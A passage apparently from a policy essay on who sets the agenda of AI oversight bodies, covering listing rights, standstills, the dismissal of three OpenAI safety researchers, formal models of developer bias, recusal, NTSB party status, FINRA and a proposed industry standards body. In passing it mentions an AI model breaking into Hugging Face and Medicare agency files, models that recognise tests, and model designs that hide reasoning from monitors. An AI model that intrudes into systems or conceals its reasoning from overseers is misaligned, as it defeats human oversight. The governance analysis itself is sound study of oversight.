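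The change of vote doesn't prove Osterholm's charge. The members were reviewing revised papers, and the government published a new policy on overseeing such research on the first day of the meeting, which may have reassured some of them. A majority against publishing Fouchier's paper would have required four members to switch sides. Osterholm also voted to publish Kawaoka's paper at the same meeting, so he did not oppose publication in every case. But Patterson's point about the draft agenda is only a partial answer, because a chance to comment is weaker than a right to add a speaker. If six members could have called one expert and one security official of their choice, the dispute about the agenda would have been much smaller, whichever way the vote went.

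The government also didn't have to wait until someone had dealt with the complaint. NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* lists an NIH statement of 20 April that the health secretary agreed with the board's recommendations. This was eight days after Osterholm's letter and five days before Patterson's reply. Both papers appeared by the end of June, which made the details of the experiments irreversibly public.

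### What a listed concern still needs

Osterholm's complaint was mainly about information, and the three suspicious members of the release board would face the same problem. They may have put the model on the agenda, but if the developer's staff are the only witnesses, the other six have no reason to change their minds. The right to list an item therefore needs to come with the right to call witnesses and get the relevant test records. The three should also be able to put their own motion to the vote. Otherwise the chair could limit the board to a choice between release today and release next week. In the setter model, a proposer gains from restricting choices in this way.

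Giving members more information takes up the developer's time and increases the risk of leaks. The EU's rules limit that risk by giving only the rapporteur and two contributors access to a company's documents, for a limited time. But these three know much more than the colleagues they have to persuade, and confidentiality may prevent them from explaining why they are worried. The release board could avoid that problem by letting all nine members read the records in a secure room, though this would be slower.

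Members also need enough time to use the information. On the release board, a rule might guarantee two weeks between listing an item and voting on it, and an hour of the meeting for the people who requested the item. This would leave the board less time for other work. The EU sets a deadline for the body receiving the concern, the AI Office, which must deal with an alert within two weeks. But the period starts only when the alert is complete, and the office can ask for more information before it decides. Asking for more is reasonable if the facts are unclear, but a reluctant office could also do so to postpone a decision.

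A majority finds it harder to ignore a hearing if it must give a reasoned answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a record, made before the decision takes effect, of who challenged it, whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge, and why. The public would see the name of whoever overrode a serious warning, but only an outside supervisor would see the names of the people who gave it. They also suggest counting how many decisions changed after a challenge. This count would be useful for the release board, because a board that holds thirty hearings a year and never changes a decision is probably ignoring the concerns it hears.

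The main drawback is that officials may protect themselves by refusing every release that someone has questioned, for fear of seeing their names beside a disaster. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a similar case, the surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. They would therefore judge a decision by what the official knew and whether the warning was answered, not by the outcome. They support their proposals with fifty older mechanisms from other fields, such as the cord that any worker on a Toyota line can pull to stop production without being punished. These show that organisations can work under such rules, but not how much the rules would reduce AI accidents.

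Written answers can also become a formality, as they did when American drug regulators had to explain why they had not consulted a committee. An answer should at least respond to the minority's main piece of evidence and state what further evidence would change the decision. The EU regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but doesn't expressly require them when the office closes an alert without acting.

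A standstill keeps the model off the market until the hearing is over and the answer is ready. A US Supreme Court case shows why a listing right may need one. In 1992 four justices voted to hear the case of Leonel Herrera, a Texas death row prisoner. Four votes were enough for a hearing, but postponing his execution took five, and there was no fifth. The Court could decide the case only because a Texas court postponed the execution.

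Standstills cause a lot of needless delay if most concerns are false. Suppose a release board reviews 40 models a year, 36 of them harmless, and each listing halts a release for 14 days. If one signature is enough, the board delays about 13 harmless models by a total of 186 days. Requiring two signatures for a standstill reduces the total to 36 days, and requiring three reduces it to about 4. The board could therefore let one member list a matter but require two or three signatures to halt the release. These totals assume that members judge independently. If they all read the same report, requiring three signatures would still cause about 46 days of delay.

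The case for a standstill is strongest when the developer couldn't undo the release, for example because it plans to publish the model's weights. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the board might allow a limited release during the hearing and avoid most of the harm from the delay. In either case, the standstill should end on a fixed date unless a majority extends it. Otherwise, a determined minority would in effect have a veto. Somebody also has to enforce the standstill. Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without waiting for the Deployment Safety Board.

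### Staff who have no seat

A developer's own employees are often the most likely to notice a fault early, but they have none of these rights. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The researchers say they had raised concerns and worked with outsiders, while OpenAI says they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, gives the most detailed account of both sides. In the summer of 2026 Balesni had argued inside OpenAI against new model designs that would do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Researchers use the written reasoning to see what a model is doing, and OpenAI's staff had relied on it to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni circulated a written proposal and discussed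 it with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an outside safety organisation, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that showed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its investigators told Balesni that they suspected Greenblatt, and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three. Greenblatt denies having leaked confidential information.

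The researchers also deny sharing any secrets and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had done wrong. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood, the evaluators conducting the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave for dismissing him was how he had communicated with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had once needed this access for her work, had asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier, and had immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake.

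OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces the company's statement of 9 October, in which it denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR, whose report KJZZ published, that each of the three had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox as such, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

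Outsiders can't decide between these accounts, because OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation. Both could be partly true, since the researchers may have broken a rule that the company would have overlooked in someone less troublesome. OpenAI has a strong interest in protecting its designs, and a company that could never dismiss safety researchers for leaks would soon stop sharing confidential information with them.

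The effect on colleagues may be similar whichever account is right. Korbak says staff are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He is hardly a neutral witness, but an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. If OpenAI had explained its reasons to the three in writing, and an independent person had checked those reasons against the evidence, the company could have reassured its staff without revealing secrets.

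After their dismissal, the three wrote to OpenAI's board, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, as Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports. They urged the company to keep its models' reasoning visible and to keep working with outside evaluators. Within a day of them posting the letter online, OpenAI said publicly that it agreed on both points. Balesni's earlier conversations with a director and an executive seem to have produced no such public commitment. A public dispute is not a safe model for other employees, though, because these three had already lost their jobs.

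California's SB 53, the law on reporting AI incidents, gives some employees a formal way to raise concerns. Large developers must let staff who work on critical safety risks report a catastrophic danger anonymously, send them monthly updates on the company's response, and share the reports with directors at least every quarter. This is close to a listing right, except that the directors don't have to discuss the reports. The law also protects these staff against retaliation if they go to the authorities or to the right people inside the company, but not if they talk to outside evaluators. A worry about less readable models might also be too indirect to count as a catastrophic danger.

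An outside oversight body could give employees another way to raise a concern. If any member of the release board can put a matter on the agenda, an engineer who sees a danger has to convince only one of nine people. But the engineer first has to talk to that person, and Korbak says he lost his job over how he talked to an outside evaluator. He wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic's October agreement with METR has one such rule. Employees should share information with METR's staff, except in certain categories such as model architectures, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak.

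That exception covers the subject that worried the three OpenAI researchers most. Under such a rule, an engineer who thought a new architecture made a model impossible to monitor could not explain why to an evaluator. The oversight body could fix this by naming two members to hear such concerns in strict confidence and letting them put the matter on the agenda without describing the design.

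## Whether those who build the systems should set the agenda

Developers and their engineers know things about a model that no outsider knows, and engineers who bring a concern to an oversight body can share them with its members. This knowledge is the main reason to let developers help choose what such bodies review. The main reason not to is that developers also have the most to lose from a review.

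Three developers plan to make many of these choices themselves. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The body is called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

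SAFA would support outside testing before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents and determine who qualifies as an independent auditor, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. A Chinese account of the plan, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need an evaluation. Together these tasks would give SAFA influence over which models, incidents and evaluators other bodies hear about.

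Giving developers control of the agenda may mean that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic control it for all the others. The three companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The first evaluations by the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, and 李 reports a fear that competitors will find it hard to take part in writing the standards. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

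### The argument from knowledge

The case for developers has four premises:

1. An oversight body can examine only a small part of what a model does, so somebody has to choose.
2. Choosing well takes detailed knowledge of the model, such as where it failed in training and which tests it seems to recognise.
3. Developers have most of this knowledge.
4. They will gather it and share it fully only if they keep some control over what the body does with it.

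If all four are true, a body that wants to choose well should give developers some control over its agenda.

The Australian case supports the premise that developers know most. For weeks only OpenAI knew that its model had entered the Medicare agency's files, so no outsider could have asked for a review. But Hugging Face's staff noticed the break-in at their company, and outside researchers found the posts on the German wiki. In *Society bears AI risks. It must have a say in AI governance*, Upreti adds that users can detect harms that developers and experts overlook, especially when a fault affects a particular language, region or culture. Developers know more about what a model does inside the company than about how it affects people outside.

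The premise about control is more doubtful, and the conclusion depends on it. A law could require developers to disclose the information and let someone else set the agenda. Supporters of developer control can reply that a legal requirement produces only the documents someone knew to ask for. It doesn't make a company pay for a difficult test whose result others may use against it, or get an engineer to mention a suspicion she can't yet prove.

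### The argument from self-judging

The case against developers also has four premises:

1. Whoever chooses the questions can change the result, so nobody should choose them in their own case.
2. A developer profits from an early release with few conditions, while other people bear much of the harm if something goes wrong.
3. The graver a concern is, the longer it could delay a release, so a developer has most reason to leave out the matters most worth raising.
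4. An omission leaves little trace, so others can't reliably correct it later.

If these are true, developers should not decide which questions reach the body.

Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, uses a remark by Sam Altman to illustrate the gap between a developer's interests and the public's. Explaining how OpenAI's approach to guardrails differed from Anthropic's, Altman said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's agency. Austin replies that most people would refuse this trade and that nobody elected Altman to make it for them.

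A disaster would hurt the developer too, and developers don't always give in to commercial pressure. OpenAI, for example, gave up revenue when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But a developer would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster, and it may take a risk it would otherwise avoid if it expects a competitor to release first.

One weakness of the rule against judging one's own case is that, applied strictly, it would also exclude officials who want to use the model and evaluators who want the next contract. The rule is also a stronger argument against letting developers keep matters off the agenda than against letting them add matters. A developer that adds a matter is hardly judging its own case, but one that keeps a matter off may decide the case before anyone else hears of it.

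### What bias does to information

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from an adviser who knows more but wants something slightly different. To apply this to the release board, suppose that every AI model has a safe level of access s, from 0 (nobody may use it) to 1 (everyone may), and that all levels are equally likely. The board grants access a and loses (a − s)². The developer knows s but wants access of s + b, so it loses (a − s − b)². The board knows this bias b but can't check what the developer reports.

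The board can't trust an exact figure from the developer. If the bias is 0.1 and the safe level is 0.5, the developer would report 0.6 to a board that took reports at face value, and 0.7 to a board that subtracted 0.1 from every report. Only a rougher report, such as "low" or "high", can be credible.

With a bias of 0.1, the dividing line between "low" and "high" has to be at 0.3. The board grants 0.15, the middle of the lower range, after a report of "low", and 0.65, the middle of the upper range, after a report of "high". A developer whose model is at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to lie. A developer with a slightly safer model prefers to report "high", and one with a slightly more dangerous model prefers to report "low", so both report truthfully.

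In general, each range has to be 4b wider than the one below it. This leaves room for n different reports only if 2n(n − 1)b is less than 1.

| Bias b | Reports the board can tell apart | Cuts between them | Board's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 2/15 and 7/15 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | None | None | 0.083 |

In the last row the board learns nothing. It grants 0.5 every time, just as it would if the developer had stayed silent.

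The ranges are narrower at the dangerous end, so the board learns more from a warning than from a reassurance. The developer's bias does not get it looser conditions on average, because the board allows for it. The resulting decisions are worse for both sides, which gives a developer a reason to make its reports checkable.

This last point holds only if the board can choose any level of access. *Accept or Reject*, a paper on yes-or-no decisions, notes that with only two actions an adviser can also persuade. Suppose the board can only release a model or refuse, and would release it if the safe level were above 0.5. A developer with a bias of 0.1 recommends release for everything above 0.4. The average safe level of the models it recommends is 0.7, so the board follows the advice. As a result, one model in ten is released that a fully informed board would have stopped. Whether to put a matter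 on the agenda is also a yes-or-no decision. A board may therefore accept a developer's advice that a model needs no review, even though it knows the developer is biased and some of this advice is wrong.

### What control can buy

A majority in the US House of Representatives can set the House's rules, yet from the 1870s it increasingly gave up its right to amend bills that came from committees. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) explain in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* that this could make sense because a committee has little reason to do the hard work of finding out what a bill would do if members are going to rewrite it anyway.

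Their model uses the same kind of bias and the same losses, but the specialist committee first decides whether to pay for a study. The full house can see whether the committee has studied the subject, but not what it found. On the release board, the developer would take the committee's role, and the default would be access of 0.5, the board's best guess without information.

Suppose the developer has a bias of 0.1 and finds that the safe level is 0.3. If the board can't amend the proposal, the developer proposes 0.4, the level it prefers. The board accepts because 0.4 is closer to 0.3 than the default is. The board can work out the safe level from the proposal, but it has promised not to act on that knowledge. The same happens whenever the safe level is below 0.4 or above 0.8. Between those values, the board learns only roughly where the safe level is.

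With this bias, the board's average loss is 0.031 if it listens to the developer and then decides for itself, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, and 0.015 if it can only accept or reject the developer's proposal. The proposed conditions are usually somewhat looser than the board would like, but they fit the AI model better.

Control also makes the developer willing to do the study at a higher cost. Measured on the same scale as the losses, the highest cost it will accept is about 0.053 if the board can amend and 0.088 if it can't. If the study costs 0.07, a board that insists on its right to amend gets no study and loses 0.083. Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas imply that the board never does worse by giving up amendments as long as the bias is below about 0.157. If the bias is somewhat larger, giving them up helps the board only when the developer wouldn't study otherwise, and if the bias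 is very large, giving them up never helps.

In the setter model, the same take-it-or-leave-it vote only hurt the majority, because everyone already knew what each plan would do. Gilligan and Krehbiel's result is therefore the best formal support for the argument from knowledge, but it supports less than developers might want. It supports a right to word proposals but not to keep matters off the agenda, because the committee in the model is not allowed to block a matter by refusing to report it.

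The full house also decides how much control to delegate, and can see whether the committee has done its work. A release board can't easily tell from a long report whether the developer looked for the worst faults. SAFA is even further from the model, because its founders would control the standards without anyone having delegated that control to them. Austin makes a similar point about FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator on which the companies say they modelled SAFA. She thinks FINRA works only because the federal Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it.

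Giving specialists control of the agenda is just one way to get information from them. In the 1970s, after several sessions of Congress had ended without an energy law, the House created a special committee on energy. It gave the committee extra staff, chose more moderate members than many existing committees had, and allowed only the committee to offer amendments. Gilligan and Krehbiel see all three steps as ways to get better information. An AI oversight body could take the first two without the third by paying for tests and choosing less biased specialists to run them.

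Deimen and Szalay (2017) question whether an expert who controls a decision learns the right things. In their model, the expert chooses what to investigate. If he makes the decision himself, he learns which action is best for him. If he has to persuade someone else, he knows she will discount advice that serves only his own interests. For some problems, he therefore gathers information that is equally useful to both of them, and she does better by keeping the decision. A developer in control might study which safeguards annoy customers least, while one that had to convince a board would have more reason to study what worries the board.

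If the bias is small and constant, the arithmetic supports going further than Gilligan and Krehbiel do and letting the developer decide alone. The developer would always choose s + b, so the board's loss would be b², or only 0.01 with a bias of 0.1. *Accept or Reject* confirms that handing over the decision is better than listening to advice when the bias is small, but it also cites a finding by Marco Ottaviani that listening can be better when the decision-maker isn't sure how biased the adviser is.

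A release board is rarely sure how biased the developer is, and if the argument from self-judging is right, the bias also varies between models. Suppose it is 0.05 for nine models in ten and 0.3 for the tenth, the company's most valuable product. If the developer decides alone, the tenth model accounts for 80 percent of the board's total loss. Taking back control of that one case would reduce the board's loss there only from 0.09 to 0.083 if the developer were still its only source of information, so the board also needs another source.

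### When outsiders can check

Sobel and Crawford assume that the adviser can say anything without penalty and that the decision-maker has no other source of information. Neither assumption holds when there are outside tests. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts their approach with one that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it.

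Suppose a developer always wants looser conditions and can prove its test results, but doesn't have to publish them. If the board assumed a safe level of 0.5 whenever a developer published nothing, a developer with a result of 0.8 would publish. The models with unpublished results would then be worse on average, so the board would lower its estimate, and developers with middling results would want to publish too. This continues until only the worst result stays secret. In theory, even a very biased developer that controls its own data reveals almost everything.

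But this works only if the board knows that the developer has a result. If half of all developers haven't run the test, a silent developer might have no result to report. The board's best estimate for a silent developer is then about 0.41, and every developer with a worse result keeps it secret. The board can prevent this by making every developer run the test, but to do that it needs the power to name the risk.

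Outside tests are also limited to questions somebody has asked. An outside laboratory can repeat a developer's hacking test and find an inflated score, but it won't discover that a model misbehaved during training unless somebody tells it or it can search the records. This part of the argument from knowledge holds even if outsiders can inspect every published claim. It gives developers a strong case for adding items to the agenda and the body a strong case for searching their records.

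### Officials, evaluators and the public

Officials can demand information by law, and voters can remove the politicians they work for. But officials may have the same bias as the developers. Austin writes that President Trump threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory power against the companies if they tried to slow AI development. The Federal Trade Commission had also opened an investigation of the industry. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing of the White House accord, revealed the investigation the next morning, and within days joined the leadership of Trump's Super Intelligence Force. Austin argues that the administration can now approve the self-regulation it likes and threaten antitrust action against any coordination it dislikes, including a slowdown.

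If she is right, officials and developers would leave the same matters off an agenda, so putting both on a board would not balance the agenda. But her claim that every incentive favors acceleration is too strong. In June 2026 the same government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models. Officials' bias seems to change with the politics of the moment, which makes it hard to correct for, and the secrecy of the government's review makes it harder.

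Officials may also know too little. According to Asianet Newsable, some members of SAFA's working group think the government's testing centre lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. These members have an interest in saying so because they want SAFA to run additional tests itself, but the centre's small budget makes their criticism plausible.

Evaluators come closest to combining technical knowledge with independence, but they depend on developers for access and often for fees. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. The promise counts against the premise that developers share information only if they keep control, although a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment.

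SAFA could create a new dependence, because its founders would influence who counts as a qualified auditor. The working group has also considered METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a scientific adviser, along with Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. People with their knowledge would probably improve the standards, but an evaluator who helps write her own clients' agenda is no longer a fully independent check on it. Evaluators may also favour risks they already know how to test.

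The public has the best claim to decide which risks matter, since it bears them. Austin argues that AI governance has to be representative, transparent and accountable, but that a few executives and officials now make the important choices in private meetings. She cites polls in which 57 percent of Americans want immediate federal regulation and 86 percent would support independent safety standards even if these slowed development. The polls support her claim that the public's preferences differ from those of these decision-makers, but they don't show which model or danger an oversight body should examine first.

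In the release-board model, a panel that wants exactly what the public wants but knows nothing about s loses 0.083, a larger loss than a moderately biased developer would cause. Briefings can help, but whoever gives them gains influence. Frazier (2026) proposes in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values an AI model should follow. Developers would have to adopt one of the three to get certain federal contracts.

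The council's 100 members would have all the votes on which constitutions to select, but they would not draft them, and other people would have most of the agenda powers. Developers and research organisations would supply most of the candidate constitutions, and the government's testing centre would analyse them. Experts from government and industry would compile the material for the council's three-month training, and the centre would vet it. Between regular selections, the centre could call the council back and suggest amendments. The public could shape the agenda in one way, by gathering 100,000 signatures to add a proposal to the candidates.

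Citizens' panels on AI already exist, including the Snohomish Civic Assembly and Utah's Common Ground Panels. *Toward Representative AI Governance*, an article in Tech Policy Press, presents them as a path to more systematic representation. A harsher article in the same publication, *Beyond the Facade*, calls much of this "participation-washing", in which institutions collect criticism but keep complete control over the outcome. *Position* (2025), a paper that proposes a "right to AI", draws on Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, which ranks arrangements by how much power they give citizens. On such a ladder, a panel that can only comment on a finished list of questions ranks well below one that can add a question and require an answer.

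Naming a risk takes less technical knowledge than measuring it, so a public panel could name the risks and leave evaluators to measure them. The evaluators would have to explain in plain language what they had left out. The panel would still depend on others to tell it about faults that users never see.

### What would decide between the arguments

The choice between the two arguments depends mainly on how far a developer's wishes differ from the public's and how accurately outsiders can check its models. In the release-board model, the board's average loss is b² if it lets a fully informed developer decide, where b is the developer's bias. If the board relies on an outside test instead, its average loss is the square of the test's typical error, so the test is better when that error is smaller than the bias. With a bias of 0.1, a test with a typical error of 0.05 would cut the board's loss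 from 0.01 to 0.0025, but a typical error of 0.2 would raise it to 0.04.

Nobody can observe either number directly at a real company, but researchers could estimate both. Independent readers could search a random sample of training and test records and count the incidents that the developer had not referred to anyone. Two outside teams could test the same model separately, and the gap between their results would suggest the typical error. Researchers should measure the bias separately for ordinary models and for a company's most valuable ones, because an average could hide the cases that matter most.

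Whether developers should set the agenda probably depends on the subject. Outsiders can test a model's hacking skills in a sealed-off network with reasonable accuracy, so an oversight body loses little by giving developers no control over that part of the agenda. But outsiders cannot test how a model behaves during training without access to the records, so the body depends on what the developer chooses to tell it. Employee-level access of the kind Amodei promised would reduce this dependence, and with it the need to give developers control in return for information.

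On present evidence, a developer should be able to put any matter concerning its own models on the agenda and comment on how the body words a question, but not keep a matter off the agenda. Listing a matter takes some meeting time but gives the body information the developer has, whereas the body learns nothing when a matter is kept off. Whether a developer should have any control over the wording is harder to decide. Gilligan and Krehbiel's result could justify giving some control to a developer with a small bias, provided the body can take it back when an inspection of the records finds that the developer has been leaving things out.

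## Rules for developers who take part in oversight

A developer that can't keep a matter off the agenda may still influence how a body handles it, because people with ties to developers often sit on oversight bodies or advise them. Other fields limit this kind of influence in three ways. Recusal rules keep people from taking part in matters where they have a conflict of interest. Party status lets a company supply facts without voting on the findings. Rules on seats and funding limit an industry's share of the votes and how its money can be used.

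### Recusal and the choice of tests

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. He was already a senior technical adviser to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the US government's testing center was then called. He had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led its alignment research, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*.

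When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it said that in his government job he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal from all evaluations matters because an adviser who withdrew only from tests of OpenAI's models could still help judge a competitor's, and OpenAI could gain if that competitor's release were late. But the center loses his help with evaluations, which were a large part of his work there.

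It is less clear whether the recusal covers general decisions that come before any evaluation. "All model evaluations" could be read to include the choice of test methods, or only tests of particular models. The center's staff have to choose which methods to develop and how much time to spend on each danger. Suppose they have time for either a new test for deception or a better one for chemical weapons. Choosing the chemical weapons test would help any developer whose models deceive people, even though the decision isn't about a particular company. If an adviser with ties to such a developer takes part in that decision and withdraws only when the developer's model comes up for testing, the recusal comes too late. Nothing suggests that Christiano has done this.

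The promise also covers only his government role. OpenAI's safety committee may have to discuss how much access to give the center or how to respond to its findings, and the announcement contains no promise that he will stay out of those discussions.

The main federal conflict-of-interest law covers advice and recommendations as well as votes. It applies to "particular matters", which can include a policy aimed at a small, identifiable group of companies, but not to broad policy that affects many different interests. A safety standard for five frontier developers would probably count as a particular matter, while general guidance on measuring AI systems probably would not. An oversight body could avoid this uncertainty by listing the stages that a recusal covers, from the choice of topics to the final vote.

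The effect of a recusal on the vote itself depends on what happens if the board doesn't act. On the nine-member release board, a motion needs five votes no matter how many members are present. If a developer may release its model unless the board objects, recusal makes no difference to the vote, because an objection needs five votes from the other eight members whether the developer's representative votes against it or leaves the room. If the release needs the board's approval, recusal removes the developer's own vote, so the developer has to persuade five of the other members instead of four.

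Recusal is hardest to apply to people whose knowledge is rare. The Cyber Safety Review Board could replace its recused deputy chair with another security expert, but far fewer people have evaluated frontier models. If everyone with ties to a developer stayed out of general discussions of methods, the remaining staff might choose worse tests. A body could instead take written advice from these people, publish it, and let others choose the tests. This would be slower than a conversation, and some advice about dangerous capabilities would have to stay secret.

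### Party status: facts without a vote

The National Transportation Safety Board consults manufacturers in almost every major aircraft accident inquiry, relying on their knowledge but giving them no vote. Its investigator in charge invites companies, unions and other organisations whose staff can help. Their specialists join groups, each led by a board investigator, that examine the engines, the structure or the flight recorders. The rules exclude lawyers, insurers and anyone representing people claiming damages. At the end, each party may propose findings, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the probable cause.

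Under this arrangement, a manufacturer cannot keep an accident off the agenda or word the conclusions. It still influences which explanations the groups investigate, because its engineers may be the only participants who know how a part should behave. Victims' families have no comparable place in the groups.

At the end of the 1990s, the board asked the research organisation RAND to examine the arrangement. The resulting study, *Safety in the Skies* by Cynthia Lebow and colleagues, found a built-in conflict of interest, since the companies that help find the cause of a crash are often the ones that victims later sue. The conflict matters most in complicated accidents, where the board depends most on the manufacturer. RAND recommended that the board also bring in independent experts, for instance from universities and government laboratories, but did not recommend excluding the parties.

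A party to an inquiry can leave out a document that investigators don't know to ask for, on purpose or by mistake. The inquiry into TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747 that exploded off New York in 1996, is an example. Investigators traced the explosion to vapour in a fuel tank. Boeing had studied the heating of fuel in a military version of the aircraft in 1980 and was a party to the inquiry from the start, but investigators did not receive the study until 1999.

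The US National Transportation Safety Board can punish a party to an investigation that breaks its rules. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 flown by Alaska Airlines. That June, a Boeing executive gave journalists details of the investigation that were not yet public. Two days later, the board cut off Boeing's access to the information gathered in the inquiry. Boeing kept its party status but lost the right to question other participants at the public hearing, and the board said it would subpoena the records it needed.

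The sanction is a useful model for an AI body because it took away what Boeing gained from the arrangement without releasing it from its duty to supply facts. But the board imposed it because Boeing had told the public too much, which is easier to detect than withholding information from investigators. In March 2024 the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, had complained to senators that Boeing still had not identified the workers who dealt with the panel. Boeing also had no record of the panel's removal at the factory, so the board could not get one by subpoena.

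AI incidents are a harder case than aircraft accidents because the developer usually has the only copies of the model and its logs, whereas investigators can recover an aircraft's parts from the crash site. Party status would therefore protect an AI inquiry only if developers had to keep those logs, and the exact version of the model, from the moment they noticed an incident.

### Seats and funding: the case of FINRA

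FINRA, the American stockbrokers' regulator, gives the industry votes on its board but not a majority. The full board has 22 seats, with 11 for public governors, 10 for the industry and one for the chief executive. Brokerage firms fill seven of the industry seats by electing three governors from small firms, one from a medium-sized firm and three from large ones. This gives small competitors a say when the board discusses rules that large firms could more easily afford to follow.

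The public governors outnumber the industry governors but can't pass a motion alone, because a motion needs 12 votes if all 22 governors vote. The industry governors could pass one with the votes of the chief executive and one public governor. Nguyen and colleagues also warn of "composition drift" as public members' conflicts of interest change. FINRA's by-laws define an industry governor partly by whom the person worked for in the previous year, so someone who left a brokerage firm two years ago may qualify as a public governor.

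No study has cleanly tested whether the public majority makes FINRA's decisions better, because there is no similar regulator with a different board to compare it with. FINRA's results are mixed at best. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) that 7 percent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. The firms that hired them are partly to blame, and a weaker regulator might have caught fewer advisers.

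A second study by the same three economists, *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (2018), is more relevant to agenda control. When a customer and a brokerage firm have a dispute, FINRA gives both sides the same randomly generated list of arbitrators and an equal right to strike out names. Arbitrators who tend to favour the industry were still 40 percent more likely to be selected than those who tend to favour customers, probably because firms go through many cases and learn which arbitrators favour them, while most customers have only one case. On an AI oversight body, a developer that knows how each test works could gain a similar advantage even if all members had an equal right to choose among the tests.

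FINRA must submit its proposed rules to its federal supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them for comment and can reject them. The SEC can also change FINRA's existing rules, inspect its work and hear appeals against its penalties. But FINRA writes the proposals, and if the SEC misses the legal deadline, a proposed rule counts as approved. FINRA therefore has some of the advantages of a proposer in the setter model, though the SEC's power to change existing rules limits them.

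The government also makes FINRA's funding more secure. A firm that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so it can't stop paying because it dislikes a rule. If three developers each paid a third of a voluntary body's budget, any of them could threaten to withdraw its share. Compulsory fees would remove that threat, but a body that needs a developer's engineers and computers would still depend on that developer.

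### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The plan for SAFA grew out of a proposal for a body under a government agency. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted such a body to start work before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). etnet reported in *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had held working-group meetings since July. Sam Altman said that the main laboratories had to create a standards body even without government support.

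According to 李, the plan for a federal regulator stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Meta and Nvidia may therefore have no say in a body that their opposition helped to create.

SAFA would set benchmarks for evaluations and criteria for auditors, and spell out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require in practice. Dünya's *Yapay zekâ devleri yarışta rakip, kontrolde ortak* adds that SAFA might decide when an incident, such as a model entering an outside system, counts as "serious", and what a developer has to share about it. In 2026 OpenAI decided alone which of its models' intrusions it had to disclose, a decision it would share with two competitors under SAFA.

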